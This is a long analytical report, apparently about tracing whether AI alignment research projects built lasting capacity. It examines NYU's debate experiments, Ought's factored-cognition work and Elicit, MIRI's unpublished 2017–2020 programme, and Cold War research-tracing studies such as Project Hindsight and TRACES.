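| Transcripts of debates between people | 2023 | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, to train a model judge |
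| Prompts for model debates | February 2024 | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |

The 2022 arguments are the fairest test of what the null experiments left behind, because the group released them for later research. The two-turn experiment relied heavily on them, but largely the same people ran it. To train a judge, Khan and colleagues used 569 examples from the 2023 debates, even though two of them had helped produce the 2022 arguments.

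### What passed through the null results

The decision to hide the story from judges is the best candidate for a design choice influenced by the null results. Michael and colleagues discuss both results and list three differences in their own design: debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and judges could not read the story. They suspected that judges in the 2022 experiments had learned enough from skimming the story to pay little attention to the arguments. Their first pilots were in autumn 2022, about when the second null result came out. Samuel Bowman was last author on all three papers.

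That makes influence likely but doesn't prove it, because explaining how a design differs from an earlier one doesn't show where it came from. Michael and colleagues had at least two other sources for their 2023 design. They credit their own pilots for several main decisions, including how judges and debaters should interact. When they tried debates without questions from the judge, both sides got confused. They also describe their experiment as a variant of a design that Cotra had proposed in her case for practising on current models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had already tried that design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, and found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone.

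Smaller similarities are even harder to interpret. The single-turn experiment limited arguments to 500 characters and each extract to 250. In 2023, debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The 750-character limit equals the sum of the two earlier limits, but Michael and colleagues say they chose it after trying longer and shorter ones. A checker should record any link between the old and new limits as "unknown" unless someone on the team remembers starting from the old numbers.

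The overlap in authors between the null experiments and later debate studies is weak evidence that the null experiments trained anyone. Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar worked on the two-turn experiment and co-wrote the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. Bowman and Ethan Perez worked on the single-turn experiment and co-wrote the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. Perez already knew the subject, because he had been first author of a 2019 paper in which models competed to pick persuasive evidence from a text. Padmakumar is a better candidate because he later debated and judged in the 2023 experiment, but he had also worked on QuALITY and could have become familiar with the stories there. Alicia Parrish and Harsh Trivedi, who led both null experiments and probably learned most from them, did not co-write the debate studies by Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues or Kenton and colleagues.

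The acknowledgments show that the two later teams shared know-how. Khan and colleagues thank Julian Michael and David Rein, who co-wrote the 2023 study, for "valuable technical insights and discussions". Michael's team thanks Khan and two of his coauthors for comments on a draft. Neither team thanks Parrish, Trivedi or anyone else from the null experiments by name, though Michael's team thanks an NYU research group as a whole.

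Researchers who were not involved in the null experiments also cite them. Kenton and colleagues, whose paper shares no author with either experiment, mention both as early attempts that did not significantly improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists the single-turn paper among its references. These citations show only that the later work is connected to the null experiments, not that the experiments built capacity.

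Michael and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of use. To explain why debate might have failed in 2022, they needed to know how long the judges had, what the judges could see and how many rounds there were, all of which the published papers reported. Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and Rein, who led the 2023 study, had not worked on either null experiment. Bowman may have told them things that the papers left out, but they could have made the same comparison even if everyone involved in the null experiments had left research.

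## Ought's experiments in dividing up reasoning, and the company Elicit

From 2018 to 2020 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments with human participants, which fell short of their goal. It then built Elicit, a research assistant that became a company in 2023. Elicit may owe little to the experiments, even though Ought produced both. It would be easy to credit the experiments with Elicit, just as it was easy to credit one of the two NYU projects with the other's dataset.

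### Small tasks for people who can't see the whole

Ought studied factored cognition, which Ought (2018) described as answering hard questions by splitting the work into small pieces for individuals "who don't know the big picture". Small pieces are easier to check and, eventually, to hand over to machines. Ought wanted to find out first whether people could work this way.

In its December update, Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each. In most sessions, participants used a web app called Mosaic to work on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant usually had 90 seconds to deal with a question or split it into smaller ones for other people. Questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least an hour or two, so the groups solved only a few. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition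 seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In a second set of experiments, called Relay, each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence against splitting up work because, as Ought pointed out, some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone either.

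### From doing the task to checking the answer

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to split up tasks and had them split up the work of checking answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If an expert or a machine can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any interesting task had also required a huge number of subtasks. Finally, training a machine requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

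The new experiments were a form of debate. A judge had to say what a reviewer thought of an album but could read only 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. Neither expert could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to another judge, who had to choose between the experts' answers in the same way.

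Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies worked only in this game. Checking answers also turned out to need very large trees of questions. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. That October, Ought wrote, "We haven't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably."

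### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought then ran a simpler experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020). An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations, and another expert added quotations to undermine them. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be right. At least four people judged every step, and an argument failed if any of its steps failed.

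These are the results after the team had chosen the most favourable way to combine the judgments:

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim split into smaller claims, with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The team chose the settings separately for each row after seeing the data, which biased the percentages upward. With two other settings, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%. The most important comparison for factored cognition was between the second and third rows, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two rows really differed. Some judges in the third row had also seen more text.

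Ought reported that the method could distinguish "some valid from invalid arguments", but that judges disagreed so much that it was "brittle in its current form". Ought had wanted to show that accuracy improves as arguments get larger, but had not done so.

Ought did learn why some arguments fooled the judges. One review called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which made it seem plausible that they were in high school. The rest of the review showed that they were older, but a rebuttal had to be a quotation, and no short quotation showed this. Ought proposed letting people explain what was wrong in their own words. It also expected larger trees and better instructions to help, but had not yet tested any of these remedies.

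### From experiments to a product

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a LessWrong post, linked to the report. Wei Dai later asked in a comment whether this was the last update and what had happened to the further experiments Ought had mentioned, but nobody replied.

In November 2020, Ought announced that it would also work on forecasting. It built a software library for this but then dropped it. In a question-and-answer thread in August 2022, Ought explained that many forecasts needed better research and reasoning more than better forecasting software. That explains its later move towards a research assistant, but not why it ended its experiments on people. If inconsistent judges persuaded Ought to replace people with language models, the experiments influenced Elicit even though they failed, but they may not have if Ought simply saw a better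 opportunity in the models.

By then Ought had ten staff and called its approach to alignment "product-driven". When asked why, Ought said that Elicit suited its research agenda, that the team liked building things, and that a product gave it better feedback. More than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month.

In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which had raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years.

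### What Elicit could have taken from the experiments

The introduction to Ought's 2022 *AMA* describes Elicit's architecture as an implementation of factored cognition. In Ought's example, a system might find out whether a study was double-blind by splitting that question into smaller ones, down to whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

This is the idea behind the experiments, so Ought had it before they began and could have built it into Elicit whatever the results were. The example also splits up a task. Ought moved away from that approach in 2019, although it said at the time that finished systems would probably split up both tasks and checking. Needing hundreds of small steps is a much bigger obstacle when people do them than when a language model does.

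A side project from 2019 is a more likely ancestor of Elicit. Ought fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system then searched Google for each part and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a public dataset. Ought called this and a similar project weak evidence that the approach was promising. Still, the system resembles a research assistant much more than a panel of people judging film reviews does.

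The code can be compared directly. Ought released early versions of Mosaic and of Patchwork, a prototype written in Python. It later released the Interactive Composition Explorer, also in Python, which helps programmers see what happens inside a program that uses a language model many times. Functions copied from Patchwork or Mosaic would show that the later tool used the earlier work. By March 2026, the later tool's GitHub page showed 563 stars and 70 forks, which measure interest in that tool.

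Elicit may also have used specific lessons from the experiments, such as limiting how much each worker reads rather than how much time they have, or combining several judgments of the same step. An internal design document that cited the experiments as the reason for either choice would be good evidence, especially if it was written before Elicit launched.

### Seven people from January 2020

The film-review report credits five people with the research and two with the software. Following all seven gives a less flattering picture than starting from Elicit's founders:

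| Person | Earlier experience | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Doctorate in cognitive science; postdoctoral research at Stanford | Chief executive of Elicit |
| Jungwon Byun | Head of growth at Upstart, a lending company | Chief operating officer of Elicit |
| William Saunders | Student at the University of Toronto | Researcher at OpenAI by 2022 |
| Owain Evans | Doctorate from MIT; AI safety research at Oxford | On Ought's board in 2023 |
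| Ben Rachbach | Software engineer; analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Unknown; not on Elicit's current staff page |
| Zachary Miller | Philosophy professor; software engineer | Unknown; not on Elicit's current staff page |
| Andrew Schreiber | Unknown | Unknown; not on Elicit's current staff page |

Elicit's *Our team* page lists 26 people, and Stuhlmüller and Byun are the only two from the experiment. Stuhlmüller already had research experience and Byun had already helped expand a company, so their current jobs are poor evidence that the experiments trained them. The list of seven in the film-review credits also omits people from the earlier work, such as Derek Elkins, whom Ought hired in November 2018 to build another prototype.

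Saunders is the best example of someone the experiments may have trained. He joined Ought as a research intern in May 2019, led its machine learning projects and worked on the film-review experiment. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) then trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with the models' help.

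Saunders and colleagues cite the film-review experiment only as background. They group it with OpenAI's human debates and NYU's single-turn experiment as studies that had "generally" produced "mixed results".

The design of the 2022 study is more suggestive. In one example, a model summarises a story set in the video game Minecraft, and the critique says that the summary should have mentioned the game. A quotation from the summary could not have shown this, because the problem is an omission. Ought's judges had often overlooked missing evidence, and Ought proposed letting people explain flaws in words to fix this. Saunders had seen that problem first-hand, but he could also have taken the idea from the 2018 debate proposal, so the coding sheet should say "unknown" under dependence.

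Saunders also worked on OpenAI's debate project, so crediting both failed projects with his 2022 paper counts his career twice. Two of his coauthors, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, had helped Ought in 2019. Wu helped it fine-tune GPT-2, so in that case the skill passed from OpenAI to Ought.

Erol Can Akbaba is easier to miss. He devised one of the strategies in Ought's 2019 game, and the film-review report thanks an "Erol C A" for many hours of work. Saunders and colleagues thank Erol Can Akbaba among the people who labelled their data. His months of judging misleading arguments were probably useful practice for finding flaws in summaries. To show that this practice mattered, a checker would have to compare his labels with those of people without it.

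### Who took up the idea of supervising each step

In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post arguing for systems whose reasoning people can supervise step by step, instead of judging only the results. That November, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches directly in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, training language models on school maths problems. In one pair of models, the one trained only on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, compared with 14.8% for the one trained on worked solutions. The difference in reasoning was much larger. Among problems answered correctly, the first model made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% and the second in 4.4%.

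Uesato and colleagues cite Stuhlmüller and Byun's post twice, first for the warning that judging only results may produce strategies people can't understand, and then as an example of others using the distinction between process and outcome. Both citations use Ought's framing, but neither passage mentions its experiments on people. Ought had named Jonathan Uesato that August as someone interested in factored cognition. The DeepMind team also describes 2020 work by Uesato and others as a particularly pure version of feedback on process, so he was working on a closely related idea before the post appeared and probably didn't depend on it.

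Ought's 2019 album-review game may have had more influence than the citations suggest. Like the game, NYU's successful 2023 debates hid the text from judges. In August 2022, shortly before NYU's pilots began, Ought had named Samuel Bowman, who led the NYU group, as someone who wanted to work on factored cognition. The game is another possible source for NYU's decision to hide the text. But the similarity might be a coincidence, since hiding the text is an obvious way to create a judge who knows less than the debaters.

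### A result of the research or a change of business

The strongest evidence that Elicit resulted from the research is a plan Ought published before the film-review results. In October 2019, Ought said it would gradually automate its human participants' work and build a platform for answering open-ended questions. Elicit looks like the next stage of that plan. Two of the experimenters founded Elicit, and the company says it "was born at Ought".

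But if Ought always intended to build such a platform, it might have done so without the experiments, and perhaps sooner. Similar products were also appearing elsewhere. In the 2022 thread, one questioner said that many startups had tried to build AI for researchers. The technology behind Elicit also improved greatly for reasons unrelated to Ought.

Ought's experiments probably helped to finance its change of direction. In January 2020, the month of the film-review report, Open Philanthropy awarded Ought about $1.6 million. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* describes Ought as conducting research on factored cognition, but general support can pay for anything an organisation does. For an earlier grant, Open Philanthropy had said that it would lean strongly towards renewal if Ought's research progress looked impressive, and that other measures of success mattered less. By that standard,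 a popular product doesn't make up for inconclusive research.

This evidence fits a change of business better. The only things shown to have passed to Elicit are the founders, the intellectual property and an idea that came before the experiments. Stuhlmüller and Byun may have learned a great deal from watching people struggle to split up questions, but to show it, they would need to name a decision they would otherwise have made differently.

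Elicit has since moved further from the original research. It reported more than 200,000 monthly users when it became a company. As of 2026, it has a sales team, a head of government partnerships and staff who work with pharmaceutical companies. According to UBC Wiki, a site run by the University of British Columbia, Elicit finds papers, extracts data from them and helps reviewers decide which to include. The site also warns that around 10% of Elicit's output may be inaccurate, so users need to check it.

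Ought said in 2023 that it might resume its activities if Elicit made money for its investors. If it resumes them, Elicit's profits could pay for new alignment research, and a checker would have to decide again how much credit to give Ought's experiments with film reviews.

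## MIRI's unpublished research programme, 2017–2020

Ought and the other teams described so far left papers, posts, software or data that a checker can trace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, kept most of its research from 2017 to 2020 private, then announced that its main project had largely failed. Outsiders can't search for reuse of code that MIRI never released, so they have to start from hiring announcements, budgets and staff statements.

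### New foundations for AI

In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its older mathematical work, called agent foundations, on how to describe an AI system that has to reason about a world it is part of. Nate Soares, then executive director, explained the new directions in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

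MIRI's leaders thought that researchers lacked the basic concepts needed to direct a very capable AI system safely. They called the remedy "deconfusion", by which Soares meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. The new work had three themes:

1. Find new foundations for optimisation that would be easy to understand and direct. They would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors.
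2. Work out which parts of thinking could be made very transparent.
3. Experiment with alignment problems deeper than any that people had yet built into software.

The staff tested their intuitions by writing programs, many of them in Haskell, a language that suits mathematically minded programmers. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire a rare kind of mathematician. It now believed that good engineers could help too, so it planned to add about ten researchers in two years.

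None of these themes is a technical goal precise enough to check. Soares warned that the new methods would not sort pictures of cats any time soon, and that for now people would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments. Even someone with full access to the work might have struggled to tell how close it was to success.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from their release.

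One worry was that an idea for making AI safer might also help people build more powerful AI sooner. Soares compared two kinds of idea. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the error in a calculation could be. It makes computing more reliable but no faster, so an idea like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find.

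He also wrote that researchers shied away from ideas they might later regret sharing, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. Explaining early ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from them.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, help people elsewhere and show donors what they were paying for. Soares, MIRI's director, added that MIRI was not trying to build the field and was "simply and only aiming to directly make research progress". The programme might still have built capacity as a side effect, but nobody set out in advance what that capacity would look like.

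### Three years of spending and confidence

MIRI described its growth and progress in MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), in a fundraising post by MIRI (2019) and in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020):

| Year | Spending by all of MIRI | Research staff | MIRI's account of the new directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Just over $3.75 million | Three added | "Steady and significant" progress, though slower than it would like |
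| 2019 | About $6 million | Eight more than in late 2017 | Steady progress, but slower than expected |
| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | 20 expected from February | "Largely failed" |

MIRI spent a little over $17 million in three years. The unpublished programme cost less than that, because the total also covers agent foundations, recruitment workshops, about $300,000 for a new office and moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI did not give a separate figure for the programme.

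Soares wrote in December 2020 that the project had largely failed, meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. So MIRI, like Redwood, had no clear negative result to offer other researchers, and some of its staff still hoped to rescue the work.

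A year earlier, Soares had said that he felt less confused every week. He gave the example of the team noticing that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and precedence, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results yet, but expected some before too long. His sense of learning was a poor guide to whether the research would succeed, though he may well have learned a lot. A claim that the programme built capacity therefore needs other evidence if it rests on the same feeling.

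### Ten announced hires

A checker can start a staff list with MIRI (2017), which announced two new research fellows that March. MIRI (2018) and MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) each added two more names, and the 2019 fundraising post added another four.

| Person | Announced | Earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat | March 2017 | Pure mathematics; Google |
| Marcello Herreshoff | March 2017 | Google |
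| Buck Shlegeris | September 2018 | Software engineer at PayPal; first employee of Triplebyte |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | September 2018 | Software engineer at Cruise Automation |
| Edward Kmett | December 2018 | Prominent Haskell developer |
| James Payor | December 2018 | Three years at a software startup |
| Evan Hubinger | Late 2019 | Intern at MIRI and OpenAI; software engineer |
| Jeremy Schlatter | Late 2019 | Software engineer at Google and OpenAI |
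| Rafe Kennedy | Late 2019 | Independent researcher on existential risk |
| Seraphina Nix | Late 2019, to start in February 2020 | New graduate in mathematics |

This list is incomplete. MIRI said it had gained eight researchers in the two years to late 2019, but its review of 2018 and its 2019 fundraising post name only six of them. Announcement dates can also be later than start dates. MIRI announced Shlegeris in September 2018 but did not list him among the three researchers it added that year, so he had probably started earlier.

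Establishing who worked on the new directions is harder still. An older copy of MIRI's team page lists Eisenstat as working on logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements), which was part of the older, public research. Kmett worked mainly on programming languages, though he also helped with MIRI's engineering projects. A researcher's presence at MIRI in 2019 therefore shows a connection to the organisation, but not necessarily to the programme.

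### Where some of them went

Redwood's injury classifier paper has twelve authors, including Shlegeris, Weinstein-Raun and Nix from the list of ten. AI Watch, an independent database of people in AI safety, lists Weinstein-Raun under MIRI, Ought and Redwood. Adding up the former staff of all three organisations would count him three times, the same problem as with Saunders.

A quarter of Redwood's authors had worked in MIRI's programme, but this doesn't show that the programme trained them. Shlegeris and Weinstein-Raun were already professional software engineers, and MIRI's new directions deliberately avoided the kind of machine learning that Redwood went on to do. The programme is more likely to have trained Nix, who went to MIRI straight from university, although she had already done some research on neural networks.

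Shlegeris's most visible work at MIRI was recruitment. He interviewed applicants and decided which programmers to invite to the four-and-a-half-day AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops. The idea for Redwood's bootcamp predated his time at MIRI, but he may still have used what he learned there about choosing and teaching programmers.

The workshops may have built more capacity than the research did. MIRI held eight in 2018. One of that year's participants joined MIRI full-time, four became interns there, and several had joined other safety organisations by May 2019. MIRI ran the workshops partly to recruit engineers for its new research directions. But MIRI and its partner, the Center for Applied Rationality, could have run workshops without any secret research to recruit for. They also chose capable people who were already interested in the field, some of whom would probably have entered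 it without help.

MIRI's *Team* page still lists Eisenstat in 2026, along with Benya Fallenstein, who began a forerunner of the new directions in about 2015. In December 2020 MIRI said that some staff were leaving for different work because its research was moving away from what suited them, but it did not name them or say whether they were leaving alignment research. A full trace would have to include Herreshoff, Kmett, Payor, Schlatter, Kennedy and everyone the announcements omit.

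### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

Hubinger, who later went to Anthropic, is the alumnus whose ideas are easiest to date. He is first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019), an influential paper on how a trained AI system might pursue a goal that differs from the one its developers trained it on. The paper dates from the years of the secret programme, so someone tracing backward from it could easily credit the programme.

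MIRI listed the paper under agent foundations, which it reported separately from the new directions. "Embedded Agency", MIRI's introduction to that research, had cited the paper in 2018 under an earlier title. Hubinger worked on it that year as a MIRI research intern, with Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and three collaborators from outside. The paper was already public when MIRI announced Hubinger as a member of staff in late 2019.

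MIRI's internship and public research therefore deserve some credit for the paper. This evidence gives no reason to credit the unpublished programme, although its staff could have influenced the paper in conversation. There is better evidence that the paper influenced MIRI, which said that producing it had greatly clarified its own thinking.

In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger said he was joining because MIRI would be the easiest and most convenient place to continue his research after an internship at OpenAI. This suggests that he would have tried to do similar work elsewhere. His main subject at MIRI was also public, and included relaxed adversarial training, which Greenblatt later worked on at Redwood. In 2020 Hubinger published a long comparison of proposals for building safe AI and began mentoring two newer researchers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who each wrote a post as a result.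 This is documented capacity-building by a member of MIRI's staff, but nothing connects it to the secret work.

While working on the new research directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the problem of how an AI system can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI still described it as forthcoming in May 2019. A published proof would be the most direct public trace of the programme and would let others check at least one thing it produced.

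### What insiders say

An employee commenting in a personal capacity under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the "research push of 2020/2021" the right bet but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". By contrast, the employee thought the agent foundations team had produced a great deal of good research. The 2020/2021 push only partly overlaps with the 2017–2020 programme, so the comment may refer to a later project or to the last part of this one.

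All these people had a stake in how MIRI's work was judged. Soares was raising money when he reported steady progress in 2019, and the employee was defending MIRI's record to possible donors. Their admissions of failure are more credible than their optimism because they had reasons to avoid making them. Their statements include no example of a skill that someone learned on the secret work and later used elsewhere. Former staff could probably give one without revealing anything dangerous.

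### A public project to compare

In November 2021 MIRI took a much more open approach with what became the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million for a dataset that might help make language models easier to understand. Writers would produce text adventures in the style of a role-playing game, where a "dungeon master" describes a scene and a player responds, and would also write down the dungeon master's thoughts at every step.

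In MIRI's example, zombies attack a magical academy on the player's first day. The written thoughts include the facts that the player missed the tour of the building, that a distant shout comes from a student who has just found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. MIRI hoped to train a model to write such thoughts first and then use them to continue the story. If someone changed the thoughts, the story should change to match, which would show that the thoughts were guiding it.

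MIRI planned to pay $20,000 each for ten adventures, then $1 million for 100 more. Each would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts. MIRI guessed that 100 of them would take about 20 years of writers' time.

Soares also said in advance how this project might build capacity. He wrote that MIRI's main bottleneck was its ability to carry out projects like this one. He hoped to find someone who could manage the writers and then lead other projects, or at least to learn what MIRI had been doing wrong. An attempt to build the dataset privately in mid-2021 had gone too slowly.

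Writers produced some of the text. In January 2022 MIRI pointed to a successful partial adventure, and a year later some writers were still working on full ones it had approved. In March 2023 it replaced the $20,000 prizes with $10 per step for new work, which halved the pay for an adventure of 1,000 steps. It stopped recruiting writers that October, and MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped for a new kind of dataset and for someone to build an organisation around it, but reported that "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also advanced, so data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful.

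A brief search of preprints and the web found no released dataset and no paper that used one. The search did not cover citation databases, so it could have missed a mention, but with no dataset available there was little to reuse. Even if the text appeared later, the writers' contributions would be hard to trace because MIRI required the right to reuse their work without naming them.

Similar projects are not evidence of reuse. *I Cast Detect Thoughts* (2022) is about training models to guide players in Dungeons and Dragons, which is close enough to MIRI's work that someone tracing its influence might suspect a link. The paper would show reuse only if its data or references included something from MIRI. The same applies to today's language models that write out their reasoning before answering. MIRI acknowledged in its 2021 announcement that others were already publishing related ideas and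 results.

### Hidden benefits or an untestable claim

The empty public record doesn't show whether the secret programme was fruitful, because MIRI's policy would have produced the same record either way. MIRI also kept open the option of sharing findings privately with other safety groups, so the work could have influenced research outside MIRI without being cited.

For the same reason, outsiders can't test the claim. If no possible record would count against it, a funder has no more reason to believe it about this programme than about any other private project with able staff. By contrast, MIRI said publicly what it wanted the Visible Thoughts Project to produce, so the absence of a dataset is evidence that the project failed. MIRI's report that it did not find the leader it was looking for is further evidence.

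The second reading is the better basis for a funding decision. Under it, the programme gets no credit for capacity until someone produces evidence, but nobody has to conclude that the secret work was worthless. The resources it used still count, including the time of a research team of up to 20 people at what *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* called the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI.

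A checker could gather some evidence without MIRI disclosing its research. In 2018 MIRI had about ten workshop participants with good prospects of joining within a year, and it made formal offers to two interns. If some of these people went elsewhere, a checker could compare their later work with that of similar people who joined. The groups would be small, and MIRI's hiring preferences might still explain any difference, but the comparison would be fairer than one between former MIRI staff and programmers in general.

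MIRI could settle more of this by releasing its records later. A list of who worked on what would separate the programme's staff from everyone else at MIRI. Dated notes could show whether an idea that a former employee published in 2022 was already in use at MIRI in 2019, and researchers could compare the Haskell code with later software. Records of what MIRI shared privately would show whether other groups received anything they could use. MIRI would need to release all the notes or let an outsider choose a sample, because its own selection would favour the ideas that turned out well. If some material still seemed dangerous, an independent reader could examine it in confidence and report only on these questions. Even complete records would not show what the same engineers would have learned in three years at another lab.

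## Tracing studies outside AI: weapons, disk drives and grant applicants

None of the five alignment projects has a ready-made comparison group. Researchers who study companies and research grants have had hundreds of cases, and some found good ways to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Two large studies in the 1960s had many cases but no such comparison, and they reached opposite conclusions about basic research.

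### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In July 1965, the US Defense Department launched Project Hindsight to find out how much recent research had improved its weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight Final Report* (1969) covers 20 weapons and other equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each one with the equipment it replaced and looked for science or technology that the older equipment lacked. They asked the new equipment's designers where an idea came from, then asked the people those designers named, and so on until they reached the originators.

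The teams documented 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They considered only work done since the Second World War. Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research not aimed at solving a particular problem.

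The National Science Foundation, which funded much undirected science, commissioned a study of its own. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) also traced backward, but from five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. Some of the traces went back to the 1850s. About 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, done with no particular application in view.

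| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment | Five innovations |
| Earliest work considered | 1945 | 1850s |
| What counted | Advances that the older equipment lacked | Key events leading to the innovation |
| Share of events without a practical target | 0.3% | About 70% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the researchers looked. In TRACES, nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. A trace that starts from a missile designed in the late 1950s and stops at 1945 would miss nearly all such work. Project Hindsight also found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Sherwin said the results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or longer.

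Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also removed old science from the count. Newton's laws, for example, weren't counted because both generations of missile relied on them. Sherwin and Isenson reported in their 1967 article *Project Hindsight* that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvements existed when engineers designed the older equipment, 10 to 20 years earlier. The comparison is still a sensible way to measure what recent research added.

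Training is a form of capacity in the sense used here, but it barely appears among the 710 events, for the same reason. More than nine in ten of the contributors whose backgrounds the Hindsight teams knew had degrees in science or engineering. The *Project Hindsight Final Report* suggests that a major benefit of undirected research was what people learned from it as undergraduates.

TRACES did not settle the matter by looking further back. Almost all technology depends on old science, so a long enough trace will nearly always find some. Computer memory owed something to early crystal research, but that doesn't show that a new grant for crystal research in 1968 would have been a better investment than one for engineering.

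The starting points also affected the results. The electron microscope and matrix isolation are tools for scientists, so tracing them unsurprisingly led to scientists. Project Hindsight started from weapons and found that the Defense Department had supported 95% of the useful work, directly or indirectly. Industry and other agencies had spent $6–7 billion on similar research between 1945 and 1963, compared with the department's $10 billion, so according to the final report they might have been expected to supply about 40% of the useful work. That baseline is a good idea, but the department had been paying for research on weapons, and a trace starting from video recorders would probably credit it with much less.

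Each of the two agencies ended up with evidence for the kind of research it funded, without having to distort anything. Someone tracing an alignment project could do the same without noticing. A trace of OpenAI's debate experiments that stopped two years after the last write-up would have missed both theoretical papers that built on them. The checker should therefore choose the time window and starting points before looking at the results, and report how changing them affects the results.

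Project Hindsight had some advantages over the history of a single project. Its teams applied one definition of an event to many systems, and two of them independently studied the same torpedo. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other and found about 90% of the other team's events. Both teams found essentially the same mix of funders, research organisations and costs, so the findings did not depend much on who did the tracing. But both teams used the same cut-off date, so comparing their results could not reveal any error it caused.

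Before development began on the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, somebody had assured the department that the necessary science and technology already existed. The dates of the events showed that this was wrong in all three cases.

Project Hindsight dealt only with work whose results were "known unequivocally to have been utilized". Its teams found that in several important cases the successful researcher had disagreed with colleagues, moved away and found new funding. But nobody counted the researchers who did the same and produced nothing useful, so the pattern doesn't show that breaking away helps.

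A later series of studies had the same limitation. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew lessons from the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which reached full-scale production. Because the sample included no cancelled weapons, it's hard to tell which features of the four programmes made them succeed.

### Patents that outlived their firms

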